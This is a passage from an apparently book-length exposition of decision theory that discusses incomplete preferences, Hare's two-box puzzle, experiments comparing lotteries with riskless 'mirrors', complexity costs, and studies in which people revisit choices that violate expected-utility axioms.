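When someone refuses to sell something sacred, their preference is usually clear. In other cases, people still have no preference after careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between the army and the priesthood. Suppose Thomas could do either and prefers neither one to the other.

He might be indifferent, which would be no problem for expected utility theory. We can test this by improving one option slightly, say by having the army offer him another $1,000 a year. He prefers this to the army's original offer, but he still doesn't prefer it to the priesthood. If he had been indifferent, the two careers would have had the same utility, and the raise would have made him prefer the army. Someone choosing between two identical $20 notes, for example, will take whichever one has an extra dollar attached.

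Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it is right, Thomas violates the completeness axiom, since he neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them. If we called his attitude indifference, he would violate transitivity instead, because he would be indifferent between the priesthood and each army offer but prefer one army offer to the other.

The quickest reply is that one career is better for Thomas, or they are exactly equal, and he doesn't know which. Expected utility theory can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. He could assign a 50 percent probability to each career being the better one and maximise expected utility. If this reply is right, more information should also help, so Thomas could spend a month in a barracks and a month in a seminary. But people sometimes remain undecided when they know both options well, and then it is unclear what fact they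 are missing. Another view is that "better" is vague, like "bald", and has no definite answer in borderline cases.

Raz holds that the two careers cannot be compared, so neither is better and they aren't equal. On this view, Thomas has reason to reject the bad careers but is free to choose among the rest. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be compared. Mozart was a greater artist than a hopeless painter, so we can compare a composer with a painter. If the painter improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be strange for one of those steps to make the comparison impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. She says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

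Chang's argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. Arguments of that form can lead to false conclusions, so Chang's isn't decisive. But Raz and Chang agree that assigning a single number to each career would misrepresent Thomas, and for the theory of choice this matters more than their disagreement. Two numbers are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, any raise breaks the tie.

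### Several utility functions that must agree

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped the completeness axiom, kept transitivity, independence and continuity, and proved that a set of utility functions can represent a person who cannot rank every pair of options. The person prefers one lottery to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function and a higher one under at least one. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, traces the approach to Robert Aumann, who showed in 1962 that incomplete preferences always fit at least one utility function. But a single function also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked, so the later result uses a set.

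For Thomas, two utility functions may be enough, one that gives more weight to adventure and one that gives more weight to faith. Both assign 0 to the career he would like least and 10 to his ideal career.

| Career | Adventure function | Faith function |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 8 | 4 |
| Army with $1,000 more | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Priesthood | 5 | 7 |
| Teaching | 6 | 5 |

Both functions rank the better-paid army post above the ordinary one, so Thomas prefers it. They rank the army and the priesthood differently, with or without the raise, so he has no preference between those careers. If each further $1,000 also adds 0.1, both functions will rank the army above the priesthood once the raise is more than $30,000. A fixed pair of functions therefore predicts how large an improvement he needs to prefer one career to the other, while just calling the careers "incomparable" does not.

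Less obviously, the repair also lets a person prefer a gamble to an option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. Thomas can't rank teaching against the army or the priesthood. But a coin toss between the army and the priesthood has an expected utility of 6.5 on the adventure function and 5.5 on the faith function, while teaching has 6 and 5, so he prefers the toss to teaching.

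Aumann's rule allows Thomas to choose any option unless he prefers another available option to it, so he may choose teaching if no coin toss is on offer. A stricter rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi allows only options that come first on at least one function, which excludes teaching because it comes second on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the functions to members of a committee. Aumann's rule excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative, while Levi's excludes any option that no member would choose. If Thomas can toss a coin, he has no good reason to teach, and that seems to favour Levi's rule.

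The set of functions replaces a single measurement with a range. The traveller who measured Rome against a gamble between Paris and the village might take Rome when the chance of Paris is below 60 percent, take the gamble when it is above 80 percent, and have no preference in between. Her utility for Rome then ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. The theory loses some of its predictions but keeps its method, because the range carries over to other choices. An even chance of Paris or Rome should be worth between 0.8 and 0.9 to her, so she should prefer it to a 75 percent chance of Paris with the village otherwise, and have no preference if the chance of Paris were 85 percent.

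A set of ordinary utility functions doesn't help with absolute rankings because, as Aryal shows, continuous functions cannot reproduce them. If a life outweighs any number of headaches, the only continuous utility function that never contradicts the ranking counts lives and ignores headaches.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Caspar Hare described a puzzle in 2010 that divides people who accept incomplete preferences. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will contain a place in the army for Thomas and which a place at a seminary, then puts a dollar in the left box. Thomas doesn't see how the coin landed, and he may take only one box. People disagree about whether he is required to take the left one.

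It seems so, because each box has an even chance of containing each career and only the left one has a dollar. On the adventure function, the right box is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5, and the left box is worth 6.5 plus a tiny amount for the dollar. On the faith function, the right box is worth 5.5 and the left slightly more. Both functions rank the left box higher, so Thomas prefers it. Hare calls this way of deciding prospectism.

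But Thomas can also consider each outcome of the coin toss separately. If the coin landed heads, the left box contains the army and a dollar, and the right box contains the priesthood. If it landed tails, the left box contains the priesthood and a dollar, and the right box contains the army. He has no preference between the two boxes' contents in either case, so he knows that he would not prefer the left box if he could see inside. This suggests that he has no reason to prefer it now.

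Hare turns this reasoning into a rule called deferentialism, which allows an option if we can make it come out best by choosing a utility function separately for each way the coin could land. If we use the faith function on heads and the adventure function on tails, the right box scores 7 against the left box's 4 on heads, and 8 against 5 on tails. The right box then averages 7.5 and the left box 4.5 plus a little for the dollar, so Thomas may take the right box.

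Hare's paper *Take the Sugar* favours taking the dollar, and the calculation helps explain why. The case for the right box depends on judging careers by faith if the coin landed heads and by adventure if it landed tails, and nothing about the coin justifies changing standards. If Thomas made a hundred choices like this between different pairs of prizes, always taking the dollar would give him the same chance of each prize and leave him $100 richer. The puzzle shows that dropping completeness weakens a natural rule of reasoning. Someone with complete preferences who would be indifferent between the boxes however the coin landed can be indifferent beforehand, but someone with gaps in their preferences might have no preference however it landed and still have reason to prefer one box beforehand.

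### Looking for gaps in people's preferences

If an experimenter makes Thomas choose, his choice won't reveal whether he preferred that option. Slightly improving one option is a better test, but it is still inconclusive. Suppose a woman is indifferent between two gambles, and a random error affects how attractive each seems to her at the moment. Adding a dollar to one may raise her chance of choosing it only from 50 to 52 percent, so she looks much like someone who can't rank them. An experimenter could ask her to choose many times, but then she might remember her earlier answers.

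In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles for money and allowed them to leave some pairs unranked. To encourage honest answers, they estimated each person's preferences from their answers and based the payment on the estimate. About 40 percent of people left at least one pair unranked, though they did not do so often. People left pairs unranked about as often when they knew the exact odds as when they didn't, which suggests that they were unsure how much they wanted the prizes, and not just how likely the prizes were. When people had to choose, their answers were less consistent.

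This is reasonable evidence that some people do not have a complete ranking, even when only money is involved. It doesn't establish how wide the gaps are, because some people who said "I don't know" might have found a preference if they had thought longer. Gambles for small sums are also a weak test of an idea that philosophers developed for choices about careers and friendships. The gaps may be much wider in those choices, but researchers can't randomly assign people to careers to find out.

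### Trading down

The traditional argument that such gaps are irrational is a version of the money pump, a series of paid swaps that takes money from someone with circular preferences. Thomas's preferences aren't circular, but he could still lose by trading. He starts with the better-paid army post. If somebody offers him the priesthood in exchange, he may accept, since he has no preference between the two. If he is then offered the ordinary army post in exchange for the priesthood, he may accept again. He has now given up $1,000 a year for nothing, even though each trade was permissible.

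This argument is weaker than the one against circular preferences, because a person with circular preferences wants to make every swap, while Thomas doesn't want to make either of his and can avoid the loss by refusing one. For the argument to work, a critic has to add that preferences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss, and someone who accepts incomplete preferences has little reason to agree.

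Thomas can also protect himself by never accepting something worse than an option he has already given up. After swapping the better-paid post for the priesthood, he refuses the ordinary post. This policy is easier for him to follow than a similar one was for Rhoda, the cautious gambler who had to take $1 million when she would by then have preferred to gamble. Thomas has no preference between the priesthood and the ordinary post, so his policy never requires him to take the option he likes less.

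The policy makes Thomas's choices depend on his past. Two seminarians with the same values may differ in what they can reasonably do next, because only one of them turned down the better-paid post. That conflicts with the usual idea that a rational person considers only what the options offer from now on. The policy is less strange as a description of how people live with large decisions. Once Thomas has become a priest, he turns down the army, and his choices then fit a single utility function that ranks the priesthood first, so an observer would conclude that he had preferred it all along.

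## Riskless payments valued as if they were gambles

People may be unsure what a gamble is worth to them. If so, the price they put on it is poor evidence of their attitude to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from some standard gambles and changing as little else as possible. People mispriced the riskless versions in much the same way as they mispriced the gambles.

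### A hundred boxes

In one task, 90 of 100 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out what is inside, which gives a 90 percent chance of $25. In the riskless version, called a mirror, the experimenter opens every box and pays out the total divided by 100, which is always 90 × $25 ÷ 100 = $22.50.

Oprea measured what the boxes were worth to someone by offering a list of choices between the boxes and a sure amount that rose by $1 with each row. Suppose a man prefers the boxes to $18 but prefers $19 to the boxes. He may be cautious if the boxes are a lottery, but if they are a mirror, he has turned down a sure $22.50 for $19, which no attitude to risk can justify.

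The experiment had 673 participants, including 184 in the main online version. Each faced 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. With the lotteries, they showed the fourfold pattern. They valued a 90 percent chance of gaining $25 at less than its expected value of $22.50, and a 10 percent chance at more than its expected value of $2.50. They treated a likely loss as less bad than its expected value and an unlikely loss as worse. All four departures from expected value also appeared with the mirrors, where they were on average 97 percent as strong as with the lotteries.

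Two of the tasks measured loss aversion. Half the boxes took away $10 and half paid a larger amount, and people could refuse the whole set. If the larger amount is $14, the mirror pays (14 − 10) ÷ 2 = $2 for certain, so anyone who insists on at least $16 turns down a sure $2. Many people did this, and the measured loss aversion was 80 percent as strong as in the lotteries.

People whose valuations were further from the average payoff in one version also tended to be further from it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent showed the usual pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors, which is what we would expect of everyone if the pattern came from attitudes to risk. Oprea infers that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes people make because a gamble's value is hard to work out. On this view, governments should not treat them as values when designing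 policy.

Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since the results hardly changed when there were only four boxes and the sums were easy. Oprea suggests that people go by a rough impression to avoid the effort of setting the problem up. The pattern was stronger in people who answered quickly or inconsistently. It was weaker among students playing for five times the stakes, and their loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. The claim is that pricing lotteries is an unreliable way to measure attitudes to risk, not that people have no such attitudes.

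The mirrors cast most doubt on the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, which inflate small chances of winning. The people in this experiment valued a 10 percent chance of $25 at more than $2.50, while Rhoda, the cautious gambler who squares every probability, values it at only 25 cents. She values a 90 percent chance of $25 at 0.81 × 25 = $20.25 and its mirror at $22.50, because the mirror carries no risk. The experiment therefore casts less doubt on her attitude to risk, which she could still hold on reflection.

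### Who understood the boxes?

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and concluded that the task had confused people. According to the research blog Data Colada, participants first had to answer four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, retrying each one until they got it right. Three-quarters made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median person priced mirrors at exactly the amount they paid out and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

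Many participants also gave answers that make no sense under any theory. About 21 percent put a higher price on a small chance of a prize than on a large chance of the same prize, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Even among those who made no errors on the questions, 12.4 percent did this.

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern on their own. Suppose a fifth of the participants choose a price at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50, and everyone else prices the mirrors correctly. The average price is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50 for the 10 percent mirror and 0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50 for the 90 percent mirror. The first looks too high and the second too low, although no participant has unusual preferences. The medians remain at $2.50 and $22.50.

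Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions about the rules, the average prices of mirrors still depart from the correct ones in the predicted directions, and about 75 percent of individual departures do too. The correlation between lottery and mirror prices also remains. Oprea thinks discarding everyone who made even one error is too strict, because the questions were meant to teach the rules and errors became less common from one question to the next.

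The reply is right that the median leaves out a good deal, but the 75 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. A price picked at random between $0 and $25 would be too high for a 10 percent mirror nine times in ten, and too high for a 25 percent mirror three times in four. It would be too low just as often for the 90 and 75 percent mirrors, respectively. Such guessing would therefore put at least three-quarters of the errors in the predicted direction. It would also create a correlation between lotteries and mirrors, because the same people would be guessing at both.

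Oprea could accept much of this, since guessing is one way to avoid the effort of pricing. But then the results apply to earlier studies only if people guessed as much in them, and the rate of senseless answers suggests they didn't. A simple choice between $2.50 and a 10 percent chance of $25 avoids the problem, because guessing pushes the results towards an even split. Wu ran such an experiment and found people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently. Ferdinand Vieider had earlier reported almost no difference in simple choices, so the evidence from this method is also divided.

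### Does a shared pattern make it a mistake?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, the economist Wakker (2025) accepts that people misprice mirrors but rejects the conclusion. Wakker argues that preferences about risk can share features with other preferences and still be preferences about risk, just as humans share most of their genes with other apes and are still human. Kahneman and Tversky based the pattern on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, where changes matter more than levels, and never confined it to gambles. They also thought it led to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

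Wakker traces the confusion to the word "preference". Economists usually use it to mean whatever a person chooses, and in that sense the mirrors don't refute prospect theory. Oprea, according to a footnote, uses it to mean what is good for a person by her own standards, so the claim is that prospect theory describes mistakes, which Kahneman and Tversky had already said.

This settles the question for prospect theory as a description, since a description can be accurate whether or not people are choosing well. It doesn't help someone decide whether to respect a cautious choice. The two economists largely agree on that question, but the next group of researchers doubt that the mirrors support either of them.

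### Three ways to find choices that could be better

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, report seven experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, a full understanding of the chooser's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. An improvable choice is not always a mistake. A shopper who rounds prices to save time may be right to do so, even though a calculator would have found her a better deal.

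In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. One choice was between a sure $25 and an 80 percent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. Another version offered a sure $23 instead. The sure amount was $1 above the average in half the choices and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take it 50 percent of the time. Other tasks divided both chances by five to test for the common ratio effect, in which people become less cautious when all the chances shrink.

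Each gamble had a riskless version in which every ticket in the second bag paid the same amount, but the label showed that amount as a calculation, such as 0.8 × $30. The right answer was the larger payment.

Bernheim and colleagues then applied three methods for finding improvable choices. The first checks whether people understand their options. Participants wrote down the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid, and made errors for 11 percent of the gambles. Those who got everything right took the sure amount 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't, so misreading the gambles doesn't explain the caution. But the method misses some mistakes. In about a quarter of the cases where people chose the smaller payment in the riskless tasks, they had first described the tickets perfectly.

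The second method asks people how confident they are in their choice, on a scale from 0 to 100, and treats low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. People took the sure amount 43 percent of the time when their confidence was below 50, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. The common ratio effect also reversed. By this method, the people who gambled should reconsider.

The third method, used with the mirrors, treats caution about gambles as an error because the same pattern appears in riskless tasks, where it is clearly a mistake. People took the sure amount in 76 percent of the gambles and the matching option in 64 percent of the riskless tasks. The common ratio effect was 17 percentage points with gambles and 14 without risk.

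The three methods therefore disagree about whether caution is a mistake. One implies that it isn't, another that people make a mistake when they aren't cautious, and the third that they make one when they are. To see what had gone wrong, Bernheim and colleagues first asked 600 new people why they had been less than fully confident in their choices. With gambles, it was mostly because they knew they might lose. For half of the gambles, the most important reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that suggested a better choice was available, such as not understanding the options, were the most important for only 22 percent.

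### What remained when people knew there was no risk

A simpler weakness of the third method is that its riskless tasks have to look like gambles, so people may mistake them for gambles. In 12 percent of the riskless tasks, people wrote down that an option could pay different amounts. In those tasks, they chose the safe-looking option 71 percent of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other tasks, the figures were 53 percent and 4 points.

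Bernheim and colleagues also tried to prevent the confusion. In one experiment, a red box on the screen reminded people that the task involved no risk. In another, 1,200 people saw a format closer to the original boxes, in which the experimenter added up the whole bag and divided by 100. Half of them also saw a reminder. The table compares how often people chose the safe or safe-looking option, and the size of the common ratio effect in percentage points.

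| Condition | Safe option, gambles | Safe-looking option, no risk | Common ratio effect, gambles | Common ratio effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Wrote out the tickets before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Red reminder | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 |
| Whole bag added up, no reminder | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Whole bag added up, reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |
| Whole bag added up, no quiz errors | 81% | 49% | 16 | 0 |

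Caution over gambles hardly changes from row to row, but it almost disappears in the riskless tasks. This is strong evidence against treating caution in the two kinds of task as the same error.

A small remainder still needs explaining, and Bernheim and colleagues consider six reasons people might treat riskless payments like gambles. Three would count against the cautious choices: people might misread both tasks in the same way, take the same shortcut in both, or make the same arithmetic mistakes in both. The other three would not: people might mistake the riskless payment for a gamble, treat it as one so they don't have to do the sum, or do the sum but not quite trust the answer.

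The evidence favours the second group. In the red-box experiment, 82 percent of people said they had calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48 percent said they had for the gambles, so they were not approaching both in the same way. Those who calculated showed little caution in the riskless tasks but a lot in the gambles.

A further experiment, with 375 participants, supports the idea that people don't trust their own arithmetic. When only the worse option needed a calculation, 93 percent chose correctly, compared with 84 percent when only the better option needed one. The difference was much smaller when the layout of the two options was swapped. Someone who has multiplied 0.8 by 30 in her head may not feel sure that the answer is $24, and so may apply a real dislike of risk to a riskless payment.

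Oprea suggested that people who fail the comprehension questions are inattentive and take shortcuts in every task. If so, people who pass should be less cautious with gambles too. They were slightly more cautious in these experiments, but somewhat less cautious in the original data. People who made errors in the practice questions also later misread more of the riskless tasks, even though the experimenters had corrected them.

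These experiments cover caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect. They don't test loss aversion, where the case for an error may be stronger. Nor do they show that the cautious choices were wise. The woman who refuses a hundred favourable bets one at a time may understand each bet perfectly and still be making a mistake about the series. People also found the tasks hard. In the format with the whole bag and a reminder, they still chose the smaller of two certain payments 27 percent of the time, though their errors didn't lean towards caution.

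### Subtracting a cost for complexity

Another response is to put the difficulty into the formula. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, study people who value a lottery at

V = Σ p × u(x) − c

where c depends on how the probability is divided up and not on the prizes themselves. In the simplest version, c depends only on how many different prizes are possible. It is zero for a sure thing.

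The best evidence for this version comes from an experiment that Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger published in 2020. They started with a 40 percent chance of $30 and a 60 percent chance of $20, then split the lower prize into a 30 percent chance of $19.50 and a 30 percent chance of $20.50. This kept the average at $24, and Dong and Mononen calculate that the extra spread should lower the gamble's value by less than a cent. The value fell by 47 cents. Moving the two lower prizes further apart, to $17 and $23, made little further difference. Listing the $20 prize twice, with a 30 percent chance each time, made almost no difference, so people seem to have disliked the third possible prize itself rather than the longer list.

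If we take dollars as utility, the third prize costs 47 cents. The independence axiom then fails, because mixing two lotteries with a third can change how many prizes each has. A weaker form still holds for lotteries with the same possible prizes.

A cost of this kind also produces the Allais choices. The sure million has one possible outcome, and the gamble with a 99 percent chance of a prize has three. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the gamble is worth 1.09 − c, so a person takes the sure million if c is above 0.09. The options in the second choice have two outcomes each, so their costs cancel and the person picks the one with a chance of $5 million. But if utility is proportional to money up to the first million, 0.09 is the utility of $90,000, which is a lot to pay to avoid thinking about two more outcomes.

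Small bets raise the opposite problem. Suppose someone values a bet at its average payoff minus $6 for having a second possible prize. At any level of wealth, she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, because its average payoff is only $5. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above $1,012. Few people who refuse the small bet would accept the large one on those terms.

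*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) proposes a complexity penalty that grows with the stakes. It defines a lottery's complexity as its average distance from the sure outcome that best approximates it, and subtracts λ times that distance, where λ measures how much the person dislikes complexity. An even chance of winning or losing $100 is then more complex than a lottery with a hundred possible results between a loss of 50 cents and a gain of 50 cents, because the second lottery's results are all close to $0.

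On this measure, splitting the $20 prize should hardly matter if distance is in dollars. The best single summary of the original gamble is $20, and the average distance from it is 0.4 × 10 = $4. After the split, the best summary is $20.50, and the average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 9.50 = $4.10. This 10-cent rise in average distance would lower the gamble's value by 47 cents only if λ were 4.7. The original gamble would then be worth 24 − 4.7 × 4 = $5.20, although it never pays less than $20. Principi allows people to perceive distances differently, so someone who sees any two different prizes as equally far apart could react more strongly to the split.

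When distances are measured in dollars, the complexity cost is also hard to tell apart from an attitude to risk. If λ is one third, the original gamble is worth 24 − 4/3 = $22.67. Buchak's formula gives the same value if the risk function turns a probability of 0.4 into 0.267, and a single convex risk function reproduces the complexity cost for every gamble over money. Two people could therefore make identical choices, one because they find gambles hard to think about and the other because they want protection against bad results. Principi describes dislike of complexity as a "cognitive component of risk aversion", but choices between gambles could not distinguish it from the other components.

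Neither cost explains the whole fourfold pattern. Subtracting something from the value of every gamble would make a 10 percent chance of $25 worth less than its expected value of $2.50, but people price it at more. The difficulty of valuing a gamble must therefore sometimes raise its price, as happens when people's estimates drift towards the middle of the range.

### Blurred numbers

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, explain caution without a curved utility function or a cost. They start from an experiment that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951. One participant could repeatedly pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. He accepted increasingly often as the prize rose, whereas someone maximising expected utility would have refused every bet with a prize below some amount and accepted every bet with a prize above it. On average, he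 wanted to win more than 5.5 cents before he would risk losing 5. By Rabin's reasoning, someone who had the same requirement at every level of wealth would refuse to risk 84 cents for any prize.

People judge weights and brightness in the same gradual way. Because each impression contains some random error, they identify the heavier of two objects more often as the difference in weight grows. Khaw and colleagues propose that people also perceive amounts of money imprecisely and sensibly allow for this. An unusually large impression is probably an overestimate, so it makes sense to adjust it towards what is typical.

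An example shows how this leads to caution. Suppose a woman is used to amounts of about $10, and her impression of any amount falls a fifth of the way from the true figure towards $10. She can have $10 for certain or an even chance of $20. The sure amount still seems like $10, but the $20 seems like $18, so the gamble seems to be worth $9 and she refuses it. She won't prefer the gamble until the prize is above $22.50. Since her impressions also vary from moment to moment, she will sometimes take the gamble when the prize is $21 and sometimes refuse it when the prize is $24.

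This woman does not dislike risk. She wants as much money as possible on average, and given what she perceives, she could not do better. Her refusal, like the shopper's rounding, could therefore be improved on but is not a mistake. She should also make the same choice when the second option is half of $20 for certain, unless she stops to work it out. This prediction fits the results for the mirrors well, but it fits less well with the people who did the calculation and remained cautious only about real gambles.

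Telling people a gamble's average payoff saves them from calculating it, but Oprea mentions that earlier studies found this had little effect. Oprea's explanation is that people still have to consult their attitude to risk, which is also hard work. But a person whose caution was a settled value would ignore the average too, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. It mainly counts against the idea that people are cautious because they miscalculate the average.

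### Would she want an adviser to count it?

If the complexity penalty reflects the effort of choosing, it should disappear when someone else makes the choice. Suppose a woman asks an adviser to choose gambles for her. If she only finds them tiring to compare, she should tell the adviser to ignore how many prizes each one has. If she dislikes not knowing what will happen, she should ask the adviser to take that into account, because she will face the uncertainty whoever chooses. Dong and Mononen allow both readings, and note that complexity could even add value for someone who enjoys gambling.

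The 47-cent cost seems to reflect effort or a mistake more than something a person values. Suppose the gamble with a 40 percent chance of $30 and a 60 percent chance of $20 is changed to give a 40 percent chance of $30, a 30 percent chance of $20.20 and a 30 percent chance of $20. The new gamble never pays less than the old one, and its average is 6 cents higher. But a person who subtracts 47 cents for the third prize values it 41 cents less. It is hard to imagine her asking an adviser to turn down the extra money for her.

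In insurance, the same term could reflect something people value. Suppose a driver's car may suffer damage of $500 or $2,000, and her policy has a $510 deductible. She may owe nothing, $500 or $510. If the deductible falls to $500, she will owe either nothing or $500. Dong and Mononen predict that the policy becomes distinctly more attractive at exactly $500, because two of the possible bills become one. If she pays extra for this only when she has to compare the policies herself, she is paying to avoid effort. If she still pays extra after an adviser has explained both policies, she may want to know in advance what an accident will cost her, and that preference belongs in her utility function.

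## People shown their own inconsistent choices

Researchers can show someone that two of her choices together violate an axiom of expected utility theory, then let her choose again. If she changes one, it was probably a mistake, but if she keeps both, the theory may leave out something she values.

The statistician Leonard Savage made the Allais choices himself, although they violate the sure-thing principle, the form of independence on which his version of expected utility theory relies. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais put a pair of such choices to him and he gave the usual answers, taking the sure prize first and then the smaller chance of a larger prize. He later reconsidered them by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets. On the eleven tickets for which the options differed, both choices were between a certain prize and ten chances in eleven of a larger one, and he preferred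 the certain prize. He therefore changed his second answer to the 11 percent chance of the smaller prize. In 1954 he wrote that "I have corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original answers.

The principle requires the two answers to match but doesn't specify which one to change, so Savage could also have satisfied it by gambling both times. Someone as cautious as Rhoda could study the same tickets and keep both answers. Savage was also not a neutral subject, since he had built a theory on the principle.

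### Arguments on both sides

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried a similar test on 29 people. Anyone who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, and anyone who had followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their answers, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. But 29 people are too few for firm conclusions, and their choices didn't involve real money.

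The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people violated the principle, and 32 of them followed it after reading the argument in its favour. But 33 of the other 87 people switched to violating it after reading the opposing argument, so the number of violations rose to 61.

At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, which has no well-known argument in its favour. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, since 31 people adopted his pattern and only 16 gave it up to follow the principle. But more people had read his argument. Of those readers, 36 percent adopted his pattern, while at least 38 percent of the people who began with the pattern gave it up for the principle,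 so the two arguments seem to have been about equally persuasive.

If people tend to agree with whichever argument they have just read, their second answers are not much better evidence of their real values than their first. But in a further experiment, Kruse found that people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only one, which suggests they weren't just obeying the experimenter.

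### Accepting a rule before seeing the gambles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used people's own opinions of the axioms instead of an experimenter's arguments. In the first stage, 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered 18 rules for choosing between gambles. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, with no prizes or odds given. Six of the rules were axioms, and six were deliberately bad "control" rules that each reversed an axiom's conclusion. For example, the control rule for transitivity says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. The last six were meaningless rules that made the connection between the axioms and their controls harder to notice.

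For each rule, a student decided whether to have the experimenter apply it for her or to make the relevant choice herself, and this decision could affect her pay. For example, if she accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenter might have her play A for real money without asking her to choose between A and C. She did not know which gambles the experimenter would use, so she had a reason to decline any rule she might want to break.

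In the second stage, the students made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked these choices because people often break the axioms when making them. In the third stage, each student saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Her revised answers could also determine her pay.

On average, about 85 percent of students accepted each axiom and 11 percent accepted each control rule. But students who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

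There were 468 conflicts with the axioms. The table shows how students dealt with them, leaving out the few cases in which they changed their choices but were still inconsistent.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices | Dropped axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same answer to the same question | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | The best of three options stays best when another is removed | 78% | 2% | 19% |
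| Transitivity | No circles of preference | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two gambles share does not change which is better | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Better odds of reaching higher payoffs are preferable | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

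When students resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule by changing one or the other, they kept the rule 79 percent of the time if it was an axiom, but only 36 percent of the time if it was a control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the students' own standards, though they don't claim this about violations in general.

The case is much weaker for independence than for the six axioms together. Students changed their choices to fit independence in only a third of conflicts. In an online version with 500 people, they changed their choices in 31 percent of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 24 percent and changed neither in 40 percent. For a control rule that reverses independence, the figures were 31, 22 and 41 percent. Only 25 percent of people had accepted the control rule, against 75 percent for the axiom, and those who did may have been confused.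 Still, people were as willing to change their choices to fit a bad rule they had accepted as a good one.

The online participants also answered questions whose obvious answers are wrong, which tested whether they check their first impressions. People with below-average scores sided with independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 percent versus 17 percent). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If people changed their choices because of careful reflection, we would expect the opposite pattern.

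Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data in 2026 and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people on the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The lack of evidence for the consistency axiom may partly reflect a shortage of data, because there were only seven conflicts with its control rule to compare. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a more complicated axiom even when someone points it out.

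### Standing by a worse gamble

Stochastic dominance illustrates this problem well. Ninety percent of the students accepted it, more than accepted any other axiom, but 85 percent of those who accepted it went on to break it. One question offered these gambles:

- an 85 percent chance of $19, a 5 percent chance of $16 and a 10 percent chance of $2
- a 90 percent chance of $19, a 5 percent chance of $3 and a 5 percent chance of $2

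The second gamble is better, although the first looks better line by line because $16 is more than $3. We can see this by splitting the first gamble's 10 percent chance of $2 into two 5 percent chances, and the second's 90 percent chance of $19 into chances of 85 and 5 percent. The second gamble then pays $3 where the first pays $2, and $19 where the first pays $16, and everything else is the same.

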